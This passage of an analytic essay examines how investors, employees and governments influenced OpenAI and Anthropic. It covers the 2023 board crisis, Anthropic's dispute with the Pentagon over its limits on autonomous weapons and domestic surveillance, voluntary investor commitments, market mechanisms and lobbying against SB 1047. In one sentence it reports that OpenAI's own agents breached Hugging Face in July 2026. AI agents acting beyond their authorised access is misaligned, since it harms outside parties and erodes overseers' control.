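Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who contributed $38 million to it, brought the lawsuit in which Sutskever testified. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he proposed in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI, through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by folding it into his carmaker, Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by setting up the for-profit business.

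The case went to trial in April 2026, and Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's return. His denial deserves more weight than the anonymous accounts from 2023, since a witness who lies in court risks prosecution. But Microsoft was a defendant and had an interest in appearing to have left OpenAI to run itself.

The denial also doesn't rule out pressure, since an investor can press for an outcome without demanding it. In interviews on the Monday of the crisis, Nadella said that OpenAI's governance had to change and that he was open to Altman working at OpenAI or Microsoft. Microsoft would have kept working with Altman in both cases, and its existing rights to OpenAI's work made its position more secure.

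The verdict didn't test any of this, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. It deliberated for less than two hours, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its advisory verdict. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, so the outcome depended on events before the board crisis. Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome* notes that the jury considered none of the merits. Musk had sought more than $150 billion. OpenAI had argued that his money was a charitable donation rather than an investment, and that he knew about the move towards profit and did not object. Musk called the outcome a technicality and promised to appeal.

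Musk funded OpenAI at the start, but when he later wanted a say over its structure, he had no stock or board seat through which to get one. A court might have enforced any promises attached to his donations, but a jury decided that he had sued too late.

### Did investors govern OpenAI in those five days?

In this comparison, governing requires leverage, direction and effect, and the decision to test here is the board's reversal. Microsoft plainly had leverage, because it supplied OpenAI's computing and could hire its staff. Its direction is less clear. Nadella wanted changes in governance, but the offer to Altman could have been meant to force the board to reverse its decision, to avoid losing him to someone else, or both.

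Whatever its purpose, Microsoft's offer probably strengthened the threat by seven hundred employees to resign, because it gave them somewhere to work immediately, with computing power. Khosla's promise suggests that a new company under Altman could also have raised money, but it would have had to find chips and offices first. Without Microsoft's offer, the staff might still have won, but more slowly and with fewer signatures.

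The venture investors' aims were clearer, but their leverage was weaker. Khosla said publicly that he wanted Altman back, and reports suggest the other investors did too. However, they couldn't vote or easily sue, and they had already put their money into the company. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the staff, who also wanted Altman back. Thrive's planned share purchase may have given employees a financial reason to support his return, but many may have signed the staff letter out of loyalty or because the board had explained itself so badly.

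The staff pass all three tests because they could leave, they said what they wanted, and the board did it. Investors helped them without having to use their shareholder rights, so the limits on those rights didn't protect the directors.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's crisis began with a customer, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of the negotiations and sets out facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited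 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the use of its models and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used its models.

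Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of defence contracts because of possible spying or sabotage. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

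Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth issued a formal designation under two laws. Anthropic said in a statement that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

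Pentagon officials argued that the exceptions were unnecessary because the uses were already illegal. Many people would also prefer that an elected government, rather than a supplier, decide how an army fights. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and described his two exceptions as limits on what the technology could safely do. OpenAI signed a classified deal with the Pentagon on 27 February and said the deal contained the same two limits. Altman said the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy, which may mean that his agreement restated existing rules while Anthropic wanted a limit of its own.

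### One designation struck down and one upheld

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled in its favour on the first. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. The government had set out its reasoning in a four-page memorandum. Before the ruling, it conceded that Anthropic could not access its models once the military had installed them, and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings people can't inspect. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban.

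The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law behind the second designation covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a product, whereas the law Lin considered concerns an adversary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority therefore didn't need to find bad intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting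 judge thought this law also required malice.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for speech. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Under that finding the Pentagon was a demanding customer with unusual legal powers, whereas Lin's view implies it was also punishing a critic, which a company could not have avoided by negotiating better.

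On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation, but the Pentagon can use the second to order contractors to remove Claude from its contracts.

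### What Anthropic's investors did

The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Investors feared the wider ban because business customers provided about 80% of revenue, and many of them also sell to the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, published on 4 March and based largely on unnamed sources, describes investors' efforts to contain the damage. Amodei discussed the matter with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors called people they knew in the Trump administration. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

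Reportedly, none of these investors asked Anthropic to drop either limit. They said they supported the company and wanted it to find a solution that avoided a ban. Some thought Amodei could not be seen to give in, because he would alienate employees and the consumers who had flocked to Claude over his stance. A request to settle without giving in is fairly vague, and a company could meet it by changing its tone.

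Amazon's part is the most disputed. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. The report relies on two unnamed people who were briefed on the meeting but may not have attended it, and Amazon declined to comment. Amazon had its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect, and Anthropic's classified work ran through Amazon's cloud. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made Amazon choose between selling to the military and supplying Anthropic. The government could therefore threaten Anthropic through its largest outside investor, whatever that investor thought about autonomous weapons.

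Investors who stayed silent did not necessarily oppose the refusal. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame matters, and another told him that Anthropic had asked investors to say nothing. If the second investor is right, the company was influencing its investors in this case.

Amazon and Nvidia also belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that wrote to Hegseth on 4 March to express concern about the possible designation. The letter didn't name Anthropic. Later that month the council joined three other associations in a brief supporting the company, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company can let its trade group object without attaching its own name, so the letter and brief are weak evidence of what Amazon wanted. OpenAI is also a member, and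 it had just taken over part of Anthropic's government business.

Smaller investors spoke more freely. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had put money into the company. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would do Anthropic more good than harm, and that the company had done the right thing either way. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published an essay in Amodei's support. Anthropic had about 270 investors besides its largest holders at the time, so these four views are weak evidence of what its investors thought overall.

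Another group of investors supported Anthropic in court. The docket lists a brief from the Freedom Economy Business Association, joined by the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network, Candide Group and several others that invest partly for social ends. The docket doesn't show whether any of them owned Anthropic stock. If none did, they were acting as advocates and had no leverage over the company.

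### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic changed its position during the dispute, but the evidence suggests it did so to accommodate the Pentagon, not investors. It agreed to remove most of its restrictions in the negotiations over the "all lawful uses" clause. The court's account doesn't date that concession or mention investors in connection with it. The parties never signed a contract on those terms.

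Anthropic kept its two exceptions through the deadline, the ban and the investors' calls. On 20 November, the day after the company listed on Nasdaq, the Pentagon's Emil Michael told CNBC that it was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms still barred uses he needed, including battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those uses go beyond the two exceptions in the court record. He may have been exaggerating, or describing terms that Anthropic had offered to drop in a deal that never closed. Either way, his complaint is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't given the Pentagon what it wanted.

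Anthropic's tone may have softened. In early March Amodei apologised for an internal post, leaked the day before, that he had written within hours of Trump's announcement. Anthropic published the apology along with a statement that escalation was not in its interest. The frustrated investors wanted this kind of step, and it came while they were calling. But a chief executive would do the same after an embarrassing leak even without investor pressure, so the apology is weak evidence of their influence.

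The refusal did not visibly hurt sales either. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $19 billion in early March, and it had more than quadrupled by October. The company still warned buyers of its stock that the government's actions could cause material losses, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Investors who feared a collapse in March overestimated the damage, perhaps partly because Lin ruled against the wider ban.

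### The two crises compared

| Who applied pressure | Leverage | Direction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, on OpenAI | Computing and jobs for the staff | Change the governance; Nadella denies demanding Altman's return | Probably strengthened the staff's threat |
| Venture investors, on OpenAI | Money for employees' shares or for a new company | Bring Altman back | Hard to separate from the staff's |
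| Employees, on OpenAI | Threat of mass resignation | Bring Altman back and replace the board | Altman returned and most of the old directors left |
| Venture investors, on Anthropic | Small, since it had just raised $30 billion | Calm the dispute | None visible on the terms, perhaps some on tone |
| Amazon, on Anthropic | Computing and cloud sales | No specific request reported | None visible |
| The Pentagon, on Anthropic | Contracts and a ban on dealing with the company | Drop every restriction | Anthropic offered to drop most and kept two |

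Formal limits on investors mattered less in these crises than lawyers' attention to them would suggest. At OpenAI the limits worked as designed, since no investor could vote Altman back in, but they didn't protect the board because the threat came from people leaving. At Anthropic nobody reportedly tried to use a vote, so the crisis didn't test the trust or the special stock. The crisis would have been closer to OpenAI's if the chief executive had wanted to sign the Pentagon's clause and directors chosen by the trust had refused. The limits would then have had to hold against management, and perhaps staff, as well as investors.

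In both crises the side with the chief executive and most of the staff prevailed. Amodei himself refused the Pentagon's terms, and some investors saw the risk of losing employees as a reason for him not to back down. That fits the OpenAI case and the Harvard Law Review's argument that developers depend heavily on their researchers. But two crises are too few to separate the staff's influence from the effects of a chief executive's popularity or a customer's overreach, and staff who favoured the Pentagon's terms might have pushed Anthropic to accept them.

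Investors were more united at OpenAI, where those who made their views known wanted Altman to run either OpenAI or another venture they could fund. At Anthropic they disagreed about whether the company was right, whether the fight would hurt it much, and whether Amodei should have handled it more quietly. The split weakened their leverage, because a company under pressure from some of its owners can point to others who approve. "Investor influence" is also a poor description of what happened in March 2026 because the investors had different interests. The strategic investor had a business with the Pentagon to protect, the venture firms had an upcoming stock-market listing to think about, and some small holders had bought their stakes partly because of the company's principles.

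The government wanted fewer restrictions on the use of a powerful technology than its developer did. This dispute therefore doesn't fit the expectation that the state will be cautious and investors reckless. Another part of the government, however, restricted Anthropic's models the same year. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the department relented.

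Much of the evidence about investors comes from anonymous sources. In the OpenAI case, Khosla and Nadella spoke on the record and Nadella later testified, but the accounts of Thrive's lobbying and the possible lawsuit relied on unnamed people. The evidence is weaker in the Anthropic case, because the investors who spoke openly were small and the accounts of the large ones come almost entirely from anonymous sources. Investors worried about the Trump administration also had a reason to let reporters know they were trying to resolve the dispute. The court's account of the negotiations is much more reliable, but it describes emails and meetings between Anthropic and the Pentagon in which no investor took part.

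## Voluntary commitments, due diligence and money given for safety

The published financing terms do not cover safety, but many venture firms have publicly promised to invest responsibly in AI. These promises matter for a frontier developer only if they apply to how it trains its models and investors can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Most promises so far concern ordinary products, which are easier to judge.

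### The commitments of November 2023

On 14 November 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, helped launch the Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors in San Francisco. Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit, had drafted them with comments from her department. According to Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023), the nonprofit's founders were Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, and two former executives of the payments company Stripe, in which General Catalyst had invested. Thirty-five investors signed at the launch, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Mayfield, Felicis and IVP. SoftBank Investment Advisers, which manages SoftBank's Vision Funds, also signed.

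A company that adopts the commitments promises to do five things:

1. Govern its AI work, with internal processes that reduce risk, protect privacy and put security first.
2. Be open about how it uses AI and makes decisions.
3. Forecast the risks and benefits of what it builds.
4. Audit and test its products for safety.
5. Keep making improvements.

The funds promised less. According to Inc. Arabia's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take*, they agreed to encourage their companies to adopt the accompanying protocol, a how-to guide, and to consider it in due diligence, the checks an investor makes on a company before and after investing. A fund could meet the first commitment by sending a founder one email. It could meet the second and still invest in a startup that followed none of the protocol.

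Responsible Innovation Labs' *Responsible AI Coalition*, an early overview, called the protocol an "accountability mechanism", but nobody was responsible for checking that signatories followed it. The San Francisco Chronicle's report on the launch, republished by Government Technology as *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing*, describes general principles with no clear enforcement mechanism. A signatory that ignored them risked some embarrassment if anyone found out.

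Other investors have asked for more. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* calls on investors to insist on vigorous monitoring for as long as they hold a company. This is still voluntary, but it continues after the investment is made.

The loudest objection came from Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, who reposted the announcement on X with the words "Absolutely not." The Ben's Bites newsletter *Responsible Innovation Lab* reported that other users were mocking the signatories and treating their names as a list of investors for founders to avoid. Signing therefore put firms at a disadvantage, at least those that compete for founders by advertising how little they interfere. The reaction also suggests that a stricter pledge would have attracted fewer firms.

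The signatories had commercial reasons for signing. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said in Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) that his firm wanted people to adopt its companies' AI widely, which required assurance. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* reported before the launch that some investors also hoped to head off regulation.

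Any effect of the commitments is hard to find. Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development*, a law firm's note from the following months, puts the number of signatories at over 100 and predicts that they will look for risk forecasts, testing protocols and governance structures at the startups they consider. It is not known whether they did. The resources that Responsible Innovation Labs published up to mid-2025 include a playbook on elections and an essay on growth, but no account of what signatories had done. Checking over 100 signatories would have been expensive. MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs* records a grant of $400,000 over two years for general running costs, which wouldn't pay for many auditors, though the organisation may have had other donors.

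The pledge did little to constrain investors. For example, a SoftBank subsidiary signed it in 2023, but the parent company's published conditions for investing in OpenAI in 2025 did not cover safety. This did not breach the pledge, which never asked investors to attach conditions to their money.

### Ordinary products and frontier training

The organisers wanted to reach startups, which they thought other AI initiatives had neglected. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the group, told Fortune that big companies already had teams for responsible AI and for trust and safety, but early-stage companies did not. According to the organisers, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the effort and contributed to the protocol, and an Anthropic policy analyst sat on the core working group. Frontier developers were therefore helping to write guidance for smaller companies, many of which would build on frontier models.

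The middle column of this table applies the five clauses to a startup that sells software for ranking job applicants. The last column is hypothetical and shows what an investor would have to ask for to make the same clauses cover the training of a frontier model.

| Clause | Software that ranks job applicants | Training a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | A named manager handles complaints and privacy | Someone has the power to stop a training run |
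| Transparency | Applicants know that software ranks them | Outsiders learn what the model can do before staff use it widely |
| Forecasting | The company predicts whom it might wrongly reject | The company states in advance which abilities would make it pause |
| Testing | Auditors compare rejection rates by sex and race | Independent testers examine the model during training |
| Improvement | Engineers fix errors that customers report | Safeguards improve before the next, larger run begins |

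An investor could make considerable progress on the middle column, because the software makes thousands of decisions that a statistician can compare. A fund that finds a bad pattern can ask for a correction before the next funding round, which helps people who would otherwise have lost a job interview.

A frontier model can be dangerous before any customer has used it, for example if someone steals it or if it acts outside its limits during a test. By then there may be no record of decisions to examine. A fund that enforced all five clauses at twenty startups would not change the models those startups rent. The startups could complain to the developer as customers, but mostly about faults that affect their own products.

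### What investors say about their own checks

In March 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) announced the results of a survey of 56 venture investors in North America, Europe and elsewhere. Reframe Venture, which works with venture firms on responsible investing, ran the survey between September 2025 and February 2026 with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute, Fehlinger's employer. The researchers also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners. Some of the less flattering results appear in *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an ImpactAlpha article by Reframe Venture's research lead, Oliver Nixon, and in a June 2026 summary by the trade body UK Private Capital (2026).

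| What respondents said | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices are more likely to succeed financially | 73% (83% of those with over five years' experience) |
| Tools and infrastructure for responsible AI are a significant investment opportunity | 91% |
| They are concerned that AI could disempower the people who use it | 84% |
| Their firm includes responsible AI in due diligence | Fewer than half |
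| Their firm has enough in-house expertise | 27% |
| Their firm's AI risk assessment is "good" | 14% |

The sample is small, at 56 people. If all of them answered each question, the 73% was 41 people and the 14% was eight. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points either side of the 73%, and this one wasn't random. Reframe Venture asked its newsletter readers to fill in an anonymous form, and had 50 responses in December towards a target of 100. Readers of a newsletter on responsible investing who volunteer for a survey on it probably care about the subject more than most of their colleagues do.

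Fehlinger names the organisers but not who paid for the work. Omidyar Network, which funds technology projects with social aims, co-hosted the event where the organisers released the work. The organisers also have a stake in the findings, since Reframe Venture offers investors a due diligence tool and training in responsible AI, and Nixon's article mentions both.

The 14% is more believable than the 73% because respondents had little reason to criticize their own firms, though it is also the figure that would make a firm want training. Investors who really expected responsible companies to make more money would presumably check for responsibility as they check revenue, yet fewer than half did. Nixon attributes much of the gap between the two figures to missing expertise and to uncertainty about what regulators will require. Respondents may also have agreed with the survey question because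 doing so committed them to nothing.

Limited partners could make responsible AI harder for venture funds to ignore, because funds need their money every few years. About half of the venture investors surveyed expected responsible AI to come up in their next fundraising. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes an earlier study in which 75% of the limited partners surveyed considered harm from data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. Limited partners may ask about a risk without refusing to invest over it, and neither study established how many had ever refused.

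### What outsiders found

Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) assessed the 50 largest venture firms and three startup accelerators against the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and judged all but one firm's human rights checks inadequate. The principles, which are not legally binding, expect companies and investors to find out how their activities affect people's rights, prevent or reduce any harm, and account for what they did.

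Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), a joint project with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, applied the same idea to generative AI. It covered the ten largest venture firms with at least one investment in the field, including Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and Founders Fund, plus two accelerators, Techstars and Y Combinator. The researchers read each firm's public documents, wrote to its lawyers or senior partners in May 2023, and wrote again in November with their findings. Three of the 12 firms mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology. Only one mentioned human rights explicitly, and one said that it checked for human rights problems before investing. One helped its portfolio companies with responsible technology, and two more were preparing to.

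None of the 12 answered either letter. One of them, General Catalyst, launched the responsible AI commitments five days after the researchers sent the second.

These scores measure what firms publish, so a firm can score zero despite questioning founders closely, or score a point for a policy it has forgotten. The researchers acknowledged this and had written the letters partly to correct for it. Limited partners can still learn something from a firm's silence, because a firm that did these checks could easily have said so.

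In 2024 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre sent questions about AI investments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital and gave them three weeks to reply. None did, according to the Centre's *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had policies on human rights and on responsible AI, but none of the AI policies clearly explained how the company applied human rights checks to its investments.

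In December 2025, an investor coalition that had spent three years pressing companies on ethical AI began rating them, publishing in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) how individual companies had responded to its requests. This gives the companies a reason to respond that nobody gave the signatories of the 2023 commitments.

### Can markets price the danger?

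Voluntary promises may be weak because investors must act against their own interests to keep them. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) look for cases where safety and self-interest coincide. They argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence can make risky AI more expensive. An insurer charges more for a dangerous system, an auditor certifies a safe one, a large customer refuses to buy an uncertified one, and an investor pays less for a company that can't get certified. Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures so that insurers, auditors, customers and investors can compare AI systems. They don't claim that markets alone could protect society.

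They express an investor's view of a project in a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

RAV is the project's risk-adjusted value, E(X) is its average expected return, and σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how widely it might vary. λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a project has an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $50 million, and a safety programme costing $5 million would cut the standard deviation to $30 million. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values the project at $75 million without the programme and $80 million with it. If λ is 0.1, the values are $95 million without it and $92 million with it. The programme is worth buying only when λ is above 0.25.

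Tomei and colleagues note that λ falls when investors get excited about AI. This is a bigger problem for their argument than they acknowledge. A risk-seeking venture firm of the kind Broughman and Wansley describe has a λ below zero, so the safety programme is a cost to it with no benefit. The formula suits a bank buying software or an insurer much better than a venture fund.

The formula also includes only the investor's own money, and Tomei and colleagues say that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. If a precaution halved the chance that people would use a model to make a weapon, neither E(X) nor σ(X) would change much, except through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

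Even an investor who wanted to factor that danger into a valuation would struggle to see it in a developer's accounts and budgets. FTX's backers missed a huge theft, and stolen money is easier to trace than a dangerous ability in a model. Test results would help, but they mostly cover what the testers thought to look for. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its own agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It may have wanted independent confirmation as much as information, but a shareholder could not have foreseen the breach from quarterly figures.

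Access is a bigger obstacle than money. A fund investing $1 billion could easily pay specialists to test a model, but the developer has to let them in, and one with many willing investors can turn away a fund that insists. Private access is harder still once a developer is listed on the stock market, because American securities rules generally stop listed companies from giving selected shareholders important unpublished information unless they agree to keep it confidential.

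An investor can observe a developer's precautions more easily than the danger they address. Even a fund with no technical staff could ask whether a developer employs outside evaluators, whether it has published which results would make it stop, and whether it kept to its own rules last time. The answers are useful, but they don't show whether the precautions are good enough, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can prepare answers that make its practice look better than it is.

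Property insurance works as Tomei and colleagues hope. When insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone places, owners of commercial buildings made improvements such as new roofs. Insurers can base those premiums on long records of storm damage, but no similar records exist for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

Shared components make losses harder to insure, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it pays about $10 million in a typical year. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs $1 billion in reserve. Tomei and colleagues suggest spreading such losses through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. A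 bond would compensate victims sooner, but it would make training safer only if its price depended on the developer's precautions, which are hard to observe.

Procurement gives the most leverage of the four, but the buyer decides how to use it. A hospital may demand reliable software, but in the largest documented attempt to change a frontier developer's terms through procurement, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions.

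### Funds that invest in safety

Some investors aim to profit from safety. Nixon names two funds: ex/ante, which backs tools for privacy, security and reliable information, and Juniper Ventures, which backs companies trying to make AI secure and beneficial. These companies may improve how businesses use AI, and could one day sell testing to frontier developers. The funds gain no say in how a developer trains its models, although developers may get better tools.

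Venture investment in AI testing companies can create a conflict of interest. If a testing company earns 60% of its revenue from one frontier developer, its investors will want that contract renewed, and a severe report might end it. Financial auditors have the same problem, because the companies they audit pay them. A testing company with many clients could lose one without much harm, but there are few frontier developers to sell to.

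### Who pays for independent scrutiny

Grants avoid this problem because the company under scrutiny isn't the customer. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that was one of the two groups OpenAI called in after the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. A group with that much money from elsewhere can displease OpenAI and still keep operating.

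A growing share of the money given for AI safety may come from AI companies' own stock. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. So far only Anthropic has. The projection covers giving to every cause, and AI safety would get only part of it.

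Forty billion dollars a year is a large sum even for these companies. The stock that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away and the OpenAI Foundation's stake are together worth nearly $400 billion at the latest valuations. Spending 5% of that a year, roughly the minimum required of American private foundations, would come to about $20 billion. Reaching $40 billion would require other donors, faster spending or higher share prices.

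Stan concludes that the budget for independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly rises and falls with frontier AI valuations. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of one developer's shares and gives away 5% of its assets a year. It pays a research group to examine that developer, and the group's findings cut the share price by a fifth. The foundation has lost $2 billion and has $100 million a year less to give. The researchers would notice this even if nobody threatened them. An accident that made people want more scrutiny would also shrink the budget for it, by lowering the value of the shares that fund it.

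So money given for safety can be free of a developer's management even though the donor still depends on the developer's success. Donors can reduce that dependence by selling shares soon after a listing and spreading the proceeds, or by giving a research group several years' money at once, so that a later fall in the share price doesn't affect the grant. But a donor who sold Anthropic stock at the $380 billion valuation of early 2026 would have missed most of the rise to $1.5 trillion and had far less to give. A donor who kept the stock would also have a reason to welcome bad news about OpenAI, so perhaps should not be the only one funding people to look for it.

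## Investors and the making of AI law

An investor who can't direct a developer can still try to change the law that every developer works under, and this can cost much less than a stake large enough to bring influence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, contributed $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. At Anthropic's offering price, that sum would have bought less than 0.01 per cent of the company and no influence over it. The political effect of the contributions is harder to establish.

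### Lobbying, campaign money, public office and capture

Lobbying means trying to persuade officials about a particular rule, as when a venture firm sends its lawyer to ask a senator to delete a clause. The senator can refuse. Electoral spending influences who becomes a senator. In America much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a federal race as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. An investor who holds public office may not need to do either, because he can write the rule himself or advise the person who does.

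The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want and use it to keep competitors out. A regulator or legislature is captured when it serves the firms it is meant to control, at the public's expense, because of those firms' influence. Anyone alleging regulatory capture has to show all of this, so a governor who vetoes a bad bill isn't captured merely because investors asked him to.

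### The campaign against SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The final version covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model, or an altered version of it, from enabling mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

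Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which gives very young companies small investments and training, led investors' opposition to the bill. Y Combinator organised a letter that more than 100 startup founders signed. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied in Sacramento and reportedly hired a lobbyist close to the governor, Gavin Newsom. Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm and an early investor in Anthropic, argued against the bill on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. Some opponents warned founders that they could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. At that stage, the bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, meaning deliberately lying to the state about safety. The legislature removed the penalty in August.

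Investors were only part of the opposition to the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress also objected, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose startup had money from Andreessen Horowitz. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This was nearly the opposite of the startups' complaint. But earlier that month he had spoken publicly of a chilling effect on open-source developers, which was one of the investors' main arguments. The investors may well have influenced him, but so many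 others were pressing for the same veto that nobody can say how much. A year later Newsom signed a milder Wiener bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and has no audit requirement.

### The argument that safety rules protect large developers

Venture investors rarely say they oppose safety. They argue publicly that safety rules would help the largest developers at the expense of startups and of open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and alter.

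1. Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed. A company needs similar lawyers, documents and outside testers whether it has 30 employees or 3,000.
2. A fixed cost weighs more on a small firm. A $3 million programme would take 30% of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year, and 0.03% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion.
3. Rules that hold a developer responsible for later misuse fall hardest on open models, because the developer can't watch what people do with their copies or take the copies back.
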